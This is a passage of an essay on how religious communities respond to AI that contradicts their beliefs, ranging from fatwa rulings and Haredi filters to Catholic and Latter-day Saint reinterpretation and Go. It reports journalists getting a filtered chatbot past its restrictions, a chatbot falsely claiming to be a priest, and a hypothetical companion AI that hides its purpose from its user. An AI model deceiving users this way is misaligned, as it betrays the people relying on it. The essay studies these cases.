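One way to tell a limit from a charge of bias is to ask whether the objection would still hold if the system were always right. The objections in Dar al-Ifta's *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, a ruling from Egypt's fatwa authority, would only partly hold. The ruling forbids Muslims to rely on AI for fatwas, and some of the qualifications it demands of a mufti, such as being an upright Muslim, have nothing to do with accuracy. But much of its reasoning is that present applications contradict established rulings and lack a sound method. The same authority's ruling against AI interpretation of the Quran, described in Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026), also warns of inaccuracy.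 If engineers reduce these errors, a Muslim who obeyed because of them could ask why the ruling still stands. The Israeli rabbi Binyamin Chuta seems to have anticipated this. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, quotes him as saying that AI talks a lot of nonsense today but will improve, and that it can never be a rabbi "even if it never makes a mistake".

The limit also depends on what a ruling is. If a rabbi or mufti is trying to find the right answer, believers have some reason to listen to a system that does this more reliably. If a ruling is an act that only the holder of an office can perform, greater accuracy doesn't qualify the system to make one, just as a law student who knows the statute better than the judge still can't sentence anyone. Secular professions draw the same line when they let software read a scan but require a doctor to sign the report.

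Either way, the limit gives a community good reason to refuse an AI system's ruling on marriage or its opinion of an angel, but not to dismiss a finding that a third of a book matches a printer's pamphlets, since a graduate student with no religious office could find the same thing. Leaders who use the limit to dismiss such findings are making an ordinary claim about the system's reliability, and they owe their members evidence for it.

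Governments have sometimes undercut the principle themselves. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* describes official projects to produce fatwas with AI in Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. The Emirates dropped theirs within two years and moved to business uses of AI. In Egypt the project worsened a quarrel over how far the state may intrude on clerics' work. ChatGPT declined to issue fatwas.

### Keeping members away from it

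Religious leaders were restricting new sources of information long before computers. Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia* reports that in 1529, some thirty years after Salonika's first press opened, the city's rabbis forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis. Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews have tried to restrict the internet for long enough that the results can be observed.

In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* reports that the original goal was a total ban, but leaders soon settled for filters and for "kosher" phones that have a filter or no browser. In Israel, Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2025) puts the share of Haredim who use the internet at 28% in 2008, 42% in 2015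 and 69% now, compared with 94% of other Jews. Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022), a telephone survey of 795 people, found a higher share, around 80%. Leaders who wanted to keep people offline altogether have failed, though they may have slowed the internet's spread.

Filters have held up better, partly because many users want them. According to Ch10's *Survey*, the vast majority of Haredim with a filtered connection did not want the blocked services opened. Over 80% of respondents were afraid of becoming addicted or wasting time, and 76% worried about their children's education. Only 34% thought that going online might hurt their chances of a marriage match or a school place. People may play down social pressure when talking to a stranger on the telephone, but these answers suggest that they use filters more to protect themselves and their children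 than to satisfy their community.

A chatbot is harder to filter than a website, because one program can discuss anything. Spiriton describes a test by journalists at a computer center in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The center's filter used to allow only email and government sites. The filter's maker now inserts its own instructions into some AI systems. Within minutes, the journalists had a chatbot describing theologies without a supreme being. Posing as a yeshiva student, they also got it to encourage them to join the army, which many Haredi rabbis forbid. They were trying to get past the filter, so the test shows what a determined user can manage rather than what most users encounter.

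Hasidic leaders have responded with rules of varying strictness. The Gur dynasty forbids any dialogue with AI, even for work, and its rabbis called the danger "more severe than the completely open internet", Israel National News reported. According to Spiriton, Gur still allows some filtered tools that do not hold free conversations. The Karlin-Stolin community bars teenagers from using AI alone and lets adults use it only for specific, necessary information, according to Israel National News. Israel National News also published a warning from the leader of the Satmar Hasidim that people can reach AI even from a kosher phone. Some services do answer questions by text message. In January 2026, rabbis meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, planned a communal fast and technical steps against such services.

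Filters that are too strict for people's work may lead them to remove the filters altogether. David, a man from one of the strictest communities, told Spiriton that several of his friends had done this because filtered AI was no use to them professionally. Blocking can also cut people off from help. The Jerusalem Post reported that blocked numbers on kosher phone lines affected about half a million Haredim and included a psychiatric hotline and a child welfare service. The phone company involved denied blocking anything and said that a rabbinical committee decides which numbers to block.

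Some people use AI to help them leave their communities. Malki, a 21-year-old from an insular Hasidic community, told Spiriton that a chatbot helped her think about work, explain her decision to her parents and see that the outside world was less monstrous than she had been taught. She was already thinking of leaving when she began using it, so AI may have made her departure easier without causing it.

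The best-measured state restrictions on chatbots were not meant to protect a creed, but they show how people react to a block. Italy's privacy regulator shut off ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares Italy with an estimate of what would have happened there without the ban. People searched more for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and made more use of hard-to-block entry points to the anonymous Tor network. Workers' productivity recovered fairly quickly.

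A larger test covers countries where OpenAI itself does not offer ChatGPT, including China, Russia and Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognize scientific abstracts polished by ChatGPT from words such as "delve". They estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries. Over 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, which also had its own restrictions, and the gap appeared before the first major legal Chinese chatbot reached the public. Use was still higher in the restricted countries when the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, to allow for possibly greater demand among scientists who must publish in a foreign language.

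Scientists polishing their English differ from believers with doubts because they had a strong professional motive and probably some technical skill. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy suggesting that a ban can deter casual users even if professionals get around it. Restriction probably works best on casual users, such as a grandmother with a passing question about Genesis, and worst on people who need AI for their jobs or already have serious doubts. However, the people with serious doubts are the ones leaders most want to protect.

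### Creation science

American young-earth creationists are the best historical model of a community that built its own source of expertise. They believe God made the world within roughly the last 10,000 years, and geologists, physicists and biologists have contradicted them for generations. In 1961 the theologian John Whitcomb and the engineer Henry Morris published *The Genesis Flood*, which attributed most rock layers and fossils to Noah's flood. Two years later, Morris and others founded the Creation Research Society, which publishes a journal and whose voting members must have a graduate degree in science and sign a statement of belief. Morris later founded the Institute for Creation Research. Answers in Genesis, which Ken Ham helped start in 1994, opened a museum in Kentucky in 2007 and a full-size wooden ark in 2016.

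The movement also wrote textbooks. The Creation Research Society published *Biology: A Search for Order in Complexity* in 1970, and an Indiana court barred it from the state's public schools in 1977. In 1987 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that required schools teaching evolution to teach "creation science" as well. Private Christian schools and home-schooling parents remained free to use creationist books, but the University of California refused to count certain high school courses that relied on them toward admission. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 2008.

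A rival institution that takes real measurements can end up documenting the problem it was set up to solve. From 1997 to 2005, a team of creationist scientists studied radioactive dating. They accepted that rocks contain the products of more than 500 million years of decay at today's rates, and proposed that decay had once been enormously faster. So much decay in so little time would have released enough heat to melt the earth's crust, and the team admitted that it had no satisfactory answer to this.

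Gallup has asked Americans about human origins since 1982.

| Year | God created humans in their present form within about 10,000 years | Humans evolved, with God guiding | Humans evolved, and God had no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 44% | 38% | 9% |
| 1999 | 47% | 40% | 9% |
| 2012 | 46% | 32% | 15% |
| 2017 | 38% | 38% | 19% |
| 2019 | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| 2024 | 37% | 34% | 24% |

The share of poll respondents who chose the creationist answer held steady for thirty years, then fell somewhat while the museum and the ark were drawing crowds. The institutions did not win over the country. They may have helped keep some believers from drifting away, but the polls can't show whether they did, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

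The figures also depend on the question. Gallup asks about humans, so a person who thinks the earth is billions of years old can still choose the creationist answer. In a 2018 experiment, Pew Research Center first asked some people whether humans had evolved, and 31% said humans had always existed in their present form. When Pew offered others the option of evolution guided by God from the start, 18% said so. Many people who reject evolution in a survey may be defending God's role rather than a particular date for creation.

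### Chatbots for believers

Community-built AI is an AI system that a community makes, tunes or chooses so that its answers fit the community's beliefs. A religious community can now have such a system for much less than a museum costs. Few religious groups train a model from scratch, since most start with a general model and constrain it in one or more ways. They can write standing instructions that define its role, have it search a library of approved texts and answer from the passages it finds, or train it further on examples of the answers they want.

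Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, relies mainly on a library of Catholic documents. It cites them, so users can check whether a pope wrote what an answer attributes to him. It is a good way to find out what the Church teaches, but it does not independently test whether the teaching is true.

Others have had more trouble. In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers introduced "Father Justin", an animated priest who told users that he was a real clergyman, offered one of them absolution and approved of baptism with Gatorade. The group removed his collar and title within days. In 2023, Rest of World reported that some Indian chatbots speaking as the Hindu god Krishna condoned killing in the name of duty. In both cases, the underlying general model produced answers that the religion's own teachers would have refused to give. The Haredi filtering company faces the same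 difficulty, because it applies its instructions to a model trained on books from outside its community.

A community may not control the chatbots that speak in its name, either. Spiriton writes that "Rabbi Menachem Goldberg", who gave online Torah lessons and sold digital guides, was an AI creation, and that nobody has identified the people behind him. Leaders who teach members to trust chatbots that sound religious also make it easier for strangers to gain that trust with a chatbot of their own.

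### Grok and China's rules

Political movements do this too. Elon Musk's company xAI promoted its chatbot Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to models that Musk considered left-wing. In June 2025, a user on X complained after Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer "objectively false" and promised to work on it. In early July, xAI published new instructions for Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Days later, Grok praised Hitler on X. The company deleted posts, apologized and said a separate set of instructions had made Grok echo the users it was talking to.

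The New York Times later asked different versions of Grok the same political questions. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Changing a few sentences of instructions can therefore shift a model's answers quickly, but its owner can't easily control where they end up. In the study of religious conversion, a recent version of Grok favored atheism, which a religious conservative would hardly have chosen.

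China has turned the same aim into regulation. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. A 2024 technical standard required developers to sample their training data and leave out any source in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or harmful. They also had to keep one bank of test questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first bank and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank included questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not comply by having its model avoid politics altogether.

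These constraints work on most users, but not all. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions that the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square killings. Chinese scientists' use of ChatGPT also shows that many educated people had another system for comparison. A refusal may even lead a curious person to look elsewhere, because it reveals that the subject is sensitive.

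### Shulman's argument about demand and supply

In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman asked whether people would use AI to protect their beliefs from correction. He began with a reason for hope, which is that few people want a service that openly offers to lie to them. Even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, or "truth". If people could easily tell honest AI systems from dishonest ones, most would presumably choose the honest ones.

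Most of the cases fit. Musk promoted Grok as truth-seeking, and creationists call their work science. The Haredi survey fits less well, because those users knew exactly what their filters were for and wanted to keep them. People can want their information filtered without wanting lies. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, hoped that the idea of closing themselves off would repel most people, and that may be true of the people he knows.

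Shulman then suggested that people who would refuse open propaganda might accept it if they had an excuse. A believer could say that their religion is true by faith, notice that honest AI seems to weaken people's commitment to it, and ask their own AI companion to help them stay faithful. The companion would reason normally about plumbing and computer code but differently about doctrine. It might begin by steering the user away from thinking about how it had been set up. Shulman thought that technology acting directly on the brain might one day make the commitment permanent.

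The Answers in Genesis statement of faith already gives creationists the excuse in writing. It rules out in advance any evidence, from any field, that contradicts the clear teaching of Scripture. An AI system built to follow that rule would do what Shulman described, but openly. None of the cases so far shows a companion that conceals its purpose from the person who chose it. The creationist rule also differs from the limit set by rabbis and muftis, who deny that a machine can issue rulings, because it excludes the geological evidence itself.

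Very few scientists will defend a young earth, so expert-looking defenses of it have been scarce and expensive. He argued that cheap AI labor could give even a tiny sect a large, consistent and attractive body of argument. GPT-4o's success in persuading people of conspiracy theories suggests that he was right about the quality of such arguments. The Gallup figures are a reason to doubt that quantity would change much. Creationists greatly increased their supply of books, speakers and exhibits after 1982, but their share of the public did not grow. Footnotes may also count for less once readers know that anyone can generate a thousand of them for any claim.

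Shulman was most worried about governments. If Iran's ruling clerics saw that some AI systems weakened people's faith and others strengthened it, they would probably order more of the second kind and use them on themselves too. Officials competing to look loyal would then push each other toward extremes. A ruling party might also measure its officials' loyalty and use an AI system to increase it, until the people making decisions truly believed whatever the party said. Shulman contrasted this with the Soviet Union, where Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top while thinking much of the system was terrible, and would not use violence to hold it together. A leader like him could not rise through the kind of system Shulman feared.

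China's standard has the scores but has not visibly produced the spiral. It tests chatbots rather than officials, and its cap on refusals discourages excessive caution. Grok did swing to an extreme, but the public could see it and xAI reversed course within days, which might not happen inside a closed ministry. David's strict community has moved in the other direction, and a leading rabbi there has conceded that a ban on the internet is no longer possible. People there have to earn a living, which discourages any contest in purity. None of these cases really tests Shulman's fear, because none involves leaders taking advice from a system built to make them more loyal.

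He suggested that AI companies could refuse to supply such regimes with models for propaganda, but acknowledged that this does little once powerful models are free to download. It might help more if rulers understood the danger, since they generally do not want to delude themselves by accident.

Despite this, Shulman's best guess was that AI will greatly improve what people know and lead most of them to agree on empirical facts. Leaders want policies that work, so they have reason to want accurate advice. Many newspaper readers like flattery but also value rigor, and will move toward sources that are plainly more accurate. Even if only 5% of voters took honest AI seriously, they could swing elections.

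The retuning of Grok offers Shulman some support. Its owner had complete control of the model and still could not get all the answers he wanted. That may be because a model trained on the world's text is hard to change on one subject without side effects, or because xAI went about it clumsily and others will do better. The creationist case is less encouraging for Shulman's hope that separately trained systems will settle disputes by agreeing, as geologists do. A large minority of Americans still tell Gallup that humans are less than 10,000 years old. Agreement among experts did not persuade people who had their own experts, and Shulman accepted that a bystander without technical skill may be unable to tell a truth-seeking system from one that is only presented as truth-seeking. A member of the Lamp Chapel with two chatbots, each presented as honest, would be in that position until someone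 checked the archive.

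## Reinterpretation, when the words stay and the meaning changes

The AI system is harder to dismiss once someone has checked the archive and found the printer's pamphlets that the system had reported. A community can still keep its creed by changing what the creed means, as the young pastor of the Lamp Chapel did.

### How a community changes a meaning

The change usually involves four steps, although communities don't always take them in this order:

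1. Someone with authority narrows the claim. The pastor stops teaching that the angel supplied every word and teaches only that the angel guided Amsel.
2. The claim moves to a place the evidence can't reach, from fact to symbol or from a visible event to an invisible one. Nobody can tell from a pamphlet whether an angel guided the person copying it.
3. Leaders present the new reading as the original one. The pastor finds a letter in which Amsel described herself as a gatherer of truths.
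4. Teachers pass the new reading on to children who never learned the old one, and after a generation or two it is simply what the creed means.

The early Adventists reinterpreted the cleansing of the sanctuary as an event in heaven rather than on earth, and Jehovah's Witnesses reinterpreted Christ's rule from 1914 as invisible.

Reinterpretation can be honest, because later interpreters may have read more into a text than its writer intended. It is more convincing if someone held the new reading before the contrary evidence appeared, and if leaders admit that they or their predecessors taught something else.

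### Galileo, from 1633 to 1992

In 1616, theologians advising the Roman Inquisition judged it "formally heretical" to hold that the sun stands still at the center of the world, because this contradicted the Bible. The Church banned books that taught it and ordered Galileo to abandon it. He later published a dialogue arguing that the earth moves. In 1633 the Inquisition made him renounce the doctrine, banned the book and sentenced him to prison, which became house arrest. In its sentence, reproduced on Famous Trials, the Inquisition complained that he had answered objections from Scripture by "glossing the said Scriptures according to your own meaning".

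The foundational belief here was the truth of Scripture, more than the position of the earth. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine had written in 1615 that the earth's position was a matter of faith because the Holy Spirit had spoken about it, even if the subject itself was not. He compared denying Scripture's account of it to denying that Abraham had two sons. Galileo had already suggested a way to reconcile Scripture with a moving earth in a 1613 letter to his former student Benedetto Castelli, where he wrote that interpreters of Scripture can err even though Scripture cannot.

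The Church took more than three centuries to adopt that solution officially. George Coyne, a Jesuit astronomer who served on the papal commission that re-examined the case, traces the steps in *The Church's Most Recent Attempt to Dispel the Galileo Myth* (Coyne, 2017). An edition of Galileo's works appeared in 1744 with the Church's permission, but the Church required it to include the sentence against him alongside the dialogue and to omit the letter to Castelli. In 1758 the Church dropped its general ban on books about a moving earth but kept the ban on Galileo's dialogue.

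In the early 1820s, a priest named Settele wanted to publish a textbook that taught the earth's motion as fact. The Inquisition's cardinals wanted a solution that would "safeguard the good name of the Holy See". An official named Olivieri argued that the Church had been right to condemn Copernicus's system, because it wrongly gave the planets circular orbits, and so had nothing to take back. Settele got permission to publish, and the Church removed Galileo's dialogue from its list of banned books in 1835.

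Pope John Paul II went much further in a 1992 speech to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, published as *On the Galileo Affair*. He said theologians had been wrong to think the literal sense of Scripture settled how the physical world is built. The Bible, he said, "does not concern itself with the details of the physical world". He quoted Augustine, Bellarmine and Pope Leo XIII to show that this view was old. He also quoted Galileo's letter to Castelli and praised Galileo for reading Scripture more perceptively than his opponents.

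The speech is partly accommodation, because the pope admitted an error. Coyne complains that the pope blamed unnamed "theologians" and never mentioned the Inquisition or the two popes responsible for its actions. The pope also quoted Bellarmine's remark that a proof of the earth's motion would require great care in explaining Scripture, but left out the next sentence, in which Bellarmine said he would not believe there was such a proof until someone showed it to him. The Vatican Observatory cautions that Coyne was an astronomer rather than a historian, and his view that Bellarmine thought proof impossible is debatable. But the omission makes Bellarmine look more open to Galileo's case than he was.

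### Evolution, from 1950 to 1996

In 1909 the Pontifical Biblical Commission told Catholics not to question that God had specially created the first man and formed the first woman from him. Pius XII (1950), in *Humani Generis*, allowed experts to discuss whether the human body had evolved from earlier living matter. They had to weigh the arguments on both sides and be ready to submit to the Church's judgment, and Catholics still had to believe that God creates each soul directly. This divided the claim about human origins into two parts, and biologists could investigate only the one about the body.

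Pius did not allow the same freedom on whether humanity descends from many first parents. He wrote that it was "in no way apparent" how this could fit with the Church's teaching that everyone inherits original sin from one man, Adam. Kemp, who used newly opened Vatican archives, found that the commission drafting the document agreed without controversy to allow discussion of the human body's evolution. But its members disagreed about how firmly to reject the idea of many first parents, and Pius had to settle the question.

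In the same document, Pius attacks scholars who read the Old Testament symbolically so that "all difficulties vanish". Yet he also writes that the early chapters of Genesis, though history "in a true sense", use "simple and metaphorical language". He evidently objected less to metaphor than to scholars deciding for themselves which passages were metaphorical.

In *Message to the Pontifical Academy of Science on Evolution*, John Paul II (1996) said that new findings had led to the recognition of evolution as "more than an hypothesis". He presented this as continuous with Pius XII's position in 1950, saying that Pius had "already affirmed" that evolution and the faith did not conflict, provided Catholics kept certain fixed points in view. Pius had been less receptive to evolution than this suggests, and had rebuked people who acted as if the evolution of the human body were already proved.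 John Paul kept the doctrine that God creates the soul directly and added that scientists cannot observe the moment of passage into the spiritual realm, but he did not mention Adam.

John Paul II's message caused little trouble among Catholics. The Los Angeles Times' *Evolution Is 'More Than Just a Theory,' Pope Declares* reported that Catholic schools already taught evolution, so the next generation had learned the new reading before the pope endorsed it so strongly. Some Catholics then reinterpreted the pope. The broadcaster EWTN added a note to its copy of the message, arguing that science had moved beyond hypothesis on the evolution of the physical universe but not in biology, though the pope had been discussing the origin of life and of human beings.

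Adam remains a difficult question because most geneticists think the human population was never as small as two. In *Science, Theology, and Monogenesis* (2011), Kemp suggested that God gave rational souls to two members of a larger population, and that their descendants had children with the others until everyone alive was descended from the first two. His account, which no genetic test could contradict, keeps one Adam but gives up the idea that he was everyone's only male ancestor from his time.

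### One word in the Book of Mormon

Latter-day Saints believe that their founder, Joseph Smith, translated the Book of Mormon from ancient metal plates by the power of God. The book tells of Israelites who sailed to the Americas around 600 BC and split into two peoples, the Nephites and the Lamanites. According to KSL, a Utah broadcaster, church leaders from Smith onward have taught that Native Americans descend from the Lamanites. But geneticists trace most Native American DNA to Asia.

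The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints changed one phrase in the introduction to the Book of Mormon in 2006. Its *Summary of Approved Adjustments for the 2013 Edition of the Scriptures* includes that change and others.

| Subject | Earlier introduction | 2013 introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Lamanites | "the principal ancestors of the American Indians" | "among the ancestors of the American Indians" |
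| Peoples in the Book of Mormon | "the ancient inhabitants of the Americas" | "ancient inhabitants of the Americas" |
| Book of Abraham | "A translation from some Egyptian papyri" | "An inspired translation of the writings of Abraham" |

The church's list gives greater clarity and accuracy as the reasons for the first two changes and does not mention DNA. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' essay *Book of Mormon and DNA Studies* (2016) accepts that most Native American DNA is Asian and argues that the Book of Mormon never claimed its peoples were alone in the Americas. It says most early Latter-day Saints "assumed" the older view, and quotes Anthony Ivins, a church leader who warned in 1929 that the book does not rule out earlier or later arrivals.

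Ivins spoke decades before anyone could test DNA, so the narrower reading did not originate as a response to DNA evidence. The introduction is also a study aid rather than scripture, and the church added it only in 1981. But "assumed" understates what leaders had taught. Moore (2007) reported in *Debate renewed with change in Book of Mormon introduction* that many lifelong members had grown up believing it.

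The essay also argues that the migrants' DNA could have disappeared through genetic drift, the random loss of inherited markers. Its example is a jar of 10 red and 10 blue marbles. Someone draws 20 times, putting the marble back each time, then refills the jar in the proportions drawn and starts again. On average, one color disappears after about 28 rounds. In a jar of 20,000 marbles, half of each color, it would take about 28,000 rounds, far more than the roughly 100 human generations since 600 BC. But if only 20 of the 20,000 marbles are red at the start, red has about a two-in-three chance of disappearing within 100 rounds.

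The argument therefore works for a few families who joined a much larger population, but poorly for "principal ancestors". Critics can also point out that the Book of Mormon describes a people who lost more than 200,000 in their final battle. The old wording led people to expect Near Eastern DNA across the Americas, while the new wording gives geneticists almost nothing to look for. The church itself concludes that DNA studies can neither confirm nor refute the book's history.

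### The Book of Abraham

In 1835, Smith and others paid $2,400 for four mummies and some papyri, one of which he said contained the writings of Abraham. He published the translation in 1842. Scholars thought the papyri had burned in the Chicago fire of 1871, but in 1967 New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art gave the church ten fragments that Smith had once owned.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Translation and Historicity of the Book of Abraham* (2016) reports that, according to Egyptologists, the papyrus fragments come from standard funeral texts, were written long after Abraham would have lived, and never mention him. Egyptologists inside and outside the church agree that the characters on the fragments do not match Joseph Smith's text.

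The church offers two explanations. The first is that Smith translated a part of the papyri that is now lost. The second uses "a broader definition" of translation, in which Smith's study of the papyri prompted God to reveal Abraham's story to him, whatever the characters meant. An Egyptologist could test the first explanation if the lost papyri were found, but no papyrus could be evidence against the second.

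There is some precedent for the broader definition. *Book of Abraham and Related Manuscripts*, part of a church history project called the Joseph Smith Papers, quotes an 1842 statement by the future church president Wilford Woodruff that God was giving Smith power to translate ancient records. Woodruff and others saw the work as revelation rather than scholarship, but they also believed that Abraham's writings were on the papyri, a belief the broader definition drops.

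The claim about the Book of Abraham's origin became stronger before it became weaker. Patheos' *adjustment to the book of abraham in the new edition of the scriptures* (2013) compares the versions of the heading. The 1842 heading described the records as "purporting to be" Abraham's writings, and editors dropped those words in 1878. In 2013 the church revised the introduction but not the heading, which still describes the book as "written by his own hand, upon papyrus".

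### The end of polygamy in 1890

The pressure on the church in 1890 came from the law rather than from evidence. Smith had recorded a revelation on plural marriage in 1843, and the church was openly teaching it by mid-century. Congress passed a series of laws against the practice, and in May 1890 the Supreme Court upheld one that dissolved the church as a corporation and let the government take its property. That September Woodruff, by then president, issued a statement known as the Manifesto, advising members not to enter marriages that the law forbade. He later said that God had shown him what would happen if the church did not stop the practice, including the loss of the temples.

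Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people's moral views will converge, uses the Latter-day Saints' abandonment of polygamy as an example of how pressure to conform outwardly can eventually change what people believe. Most Latter-day Saints now disapprove of polygamy. The church's 2013 heading to the Manifesto mentions the laws against polygamy and the Supreme Court as well as the revelation, and describes monogamy as God's standard "unless He declares otherwise".

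The 1843 revelation is still scripture. Keeping it reassured most members that nothing essential had changed, but it also let dissenters argue that they were the ones who had stayed faithful. Some leaders quietly kept approving plural marriages until 1904, when the church banned them again and began to excommunicate people who entered new ones. Groups that refused to stop broke away over the following decades. They hold that an earlier president, John Taylor, received a revelation in 1886 that the practice must continue, and that the main church gave in to the government. They have tens of thousands of members today.

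### Who has the authority to revise

The Catholic Church and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints each have an office that can declare what a doctrine means. Pius XII wrote that God had entrusted the authentic interpretation of revelation only to the Church's teaching authority, and Latter-day Saints believe that their president can receive new revelation. Such an office can act quickly. Latter-day Saints, for example, accepted Woodruff's Manifesto less than two weeks after he issued it.

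The disadvantage is that the office has to defend its past rulings. Olivieri's argument about circular orbits protected the Inquisition's reputation but did nothing to explain the Bible. By contrast, a Baptist who changes their mind about Genesis only has to say that earlier Baptists misread it.

Communities that treat a fixed text as their authority also reinterpret it, but nobody can make the new reading official for everyone. Many early American fundamentalists accepted an ancient earth. Some read the days of Genesis as long ages, and the popular Scofield Reference Bible of 1909 allowed for a vast gap before the first day. Young-earth creationists later persuaded many of these fundamentalists' successors to read the days as ordinary ones again. Without a central body to approve it, a new reading has to spread one seminary or publisher at a time, and it can later be abandoned.

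A central authority that can revise doctrine does not guarantee that members will accept a scientific finding, because its leaders may choose not to use that power. In Pew Research Center's 2014 survey of American religion, about two-thirds of Catholics said humans had evolved, as did about the same share of mainline Protestants, who have no pope. Only about four in ten evangelicals agreed. The share of Latter-day Saints was close to that, and their church has no official position on evolution, although its president could settle the matter.

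### Do people leave over a revision?

There is little direct evidence. Press coverage of the 2006 change to the Book of Mormon's wording described arguments but did not count how many members left. AP's *Wording in Book of Mormon changed* reported that church leaders called the change no big deal and skeptics disagreed.

Surveys of former members give more direct evidence of why people leave. *The Next Mormons* (Jana Riess, 2019) reports a 2016 survey of more than 500 former Latter-day Saints in the United States. About three in ten said they left partly because they didn't trust leaders to tell the truth about controversial or historical issues. A larger share said they could not reconcile the church's values with their own. Neither answer shows that reinterpretation caused anyone to leave. Someone who lost trust after learning about the papyri might have left sooner if the church had insisted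 that the fragments matched the Book of Abraham.

The complaint about honesty suggests that leaders risk most when they present a new reading as the original one. Members who learned the old reading in Sunday school know this is untrue, but their children don't remember it, so the losses may fall mostly on one generation. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have followed members through a revision.

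### Reinterpretation when members have AI

Making records easier to find has already changed how one church behaves. LDS Living quotes the Latter-day Saint church as explaining that it began publishing its essays in 2013 because so much information about it was available from "questionable and often inaccurate sources". Nobody has yet documented how a church revises a doctrine when every member can ask an AI system for its history, so what follows is inference.

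An AI system with access to the Lamp Chapel's records could list every earlier statement about the dictation in seconds. Suppose it finds 215 sermons on the subject, of which 212 describe word-by-word speech and three describe general guidance. The pastor can truthfully cite the three as precedent for the new reading, though a critic can reply, also truthfully, that the chapel taught the opposite for a century. Before such lists existed, members would probably have heard only about the three sermons the pastor cited. Leaders who expect members to ask for a list may stop claiming "we have always taught this" and claim instead that some people always did, as the Latter-day Saint church did with Ivins.

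The argument would then move to which past statements were authoritative. A sermon does not bind Catholics as a council does, and the introduction to the Book of Mormon is not scripture. Communities will probably sort their past statements by authority more carefully, and they may be tempted to demote the embarrassing ones. A list of such statements can also contain invented or misattributed quotations, so a member should check a few against the originals before accusing anyone.

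AI systems can also draft the new reading. Theologians spent decades looking for ways to reconcile Genesis with geology, but a pastor could now ask for twenty ways to reconcile the angel with the pamphlets and pick one before Sunday. A system that can reconcile any creed with any finding resembles the method Pius complained about, and its success is not evidence of whether the creed is true. The pastor could check the reading by asking for an equally good defense of the opposite finding, that Amsel copied nothing. If the same reading fits both findings, the pamphlets are not evidence for or against it.

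The ability to draft new interpretations easily would probably matter most in communities with a fixed text and no central authority, where every member could bring a private reading to Bible study. Forethought argues that people who start from different ethical views and use differently trained AI advisers could end up with very different views even if none of them makes a factual or logical mistake. Interpretations of scripture could diverge in the same way. A church with a central authority would still have one official reading, but its leaders would have to defend it against alternatives that members find better argued.

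Even if a new reading can be written quickly, teaching it will remain slow. The Lamp Chapel's older members would still remember the old sermons, and the experiments with robot preachers suggest they would find a new sermon less credible if they learned that an AI system had written it.

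## Accommodation, when a community accepts the correction

The Lamp Chapel's school printed a lesson admitting that the chapel used to teach otherwise, an admission the pastor avoided. Professional Go players did much the same after 2016, and so did mathematicians in 2026. In both cases an AI system contradicted something that experts taught or took for granted, and most of them soon accepted the correction, though they still argue about what their profession is for.

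### The 3-3 invasion in Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Corners are the easiest places to enclose because the edges of the board already close off two sides. Players often open with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can then invade behind it, at the 3-3 point, and take the corner.

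Teachers long told students not to invade a corner early in the game. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that the textbook sequence gives the invader a secure corner but gives the opponent too much influence, meaning stones that face the rest of the board and help in later fights there. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, later began invading early but left out some of the textbook exchanges. This made the corner slightly less secure, but the opponent gained only moderate influence, and AlphaGo could still finish the sequence later.

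By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the early invasion in an official game. Players also had a saying that stones on the second line from the edge bring only defeat, but AlphaGo won a game after playing six of them in a row. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that "no move is impossible to play anymore". DeepMind published that remark on its own website, so it is not a neutral sample of opinion, but records of professional games also show a large change.

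### Better moves, and what players miss

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It compared the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the estimated chance after the program's preferred move. For example, if the player's move leaves a 49% chance of winning and the program's would leave 52%, the player's move is three percentage points worse. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move.

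Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues tested whether players were only repeating moves memorized from AI, and concluded that memorization could not explain all of the improvement.

Memorization clearly explains some of the shift in professional Go players' moves toward those of AI programs. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large database of professional games, compares players' moves with an AI program's choices. After 2016, players matched the program far more often in the first 50 moves, but the increase was much smaller later in the game. Opening positions recur, so players can study them at home, while later positions are usually new. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026)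 examined games up to 2026 and found that professionals now maintain positions in which the fate of one area depends heavily on others, as the strongest programs do, which would be harder to memorize.

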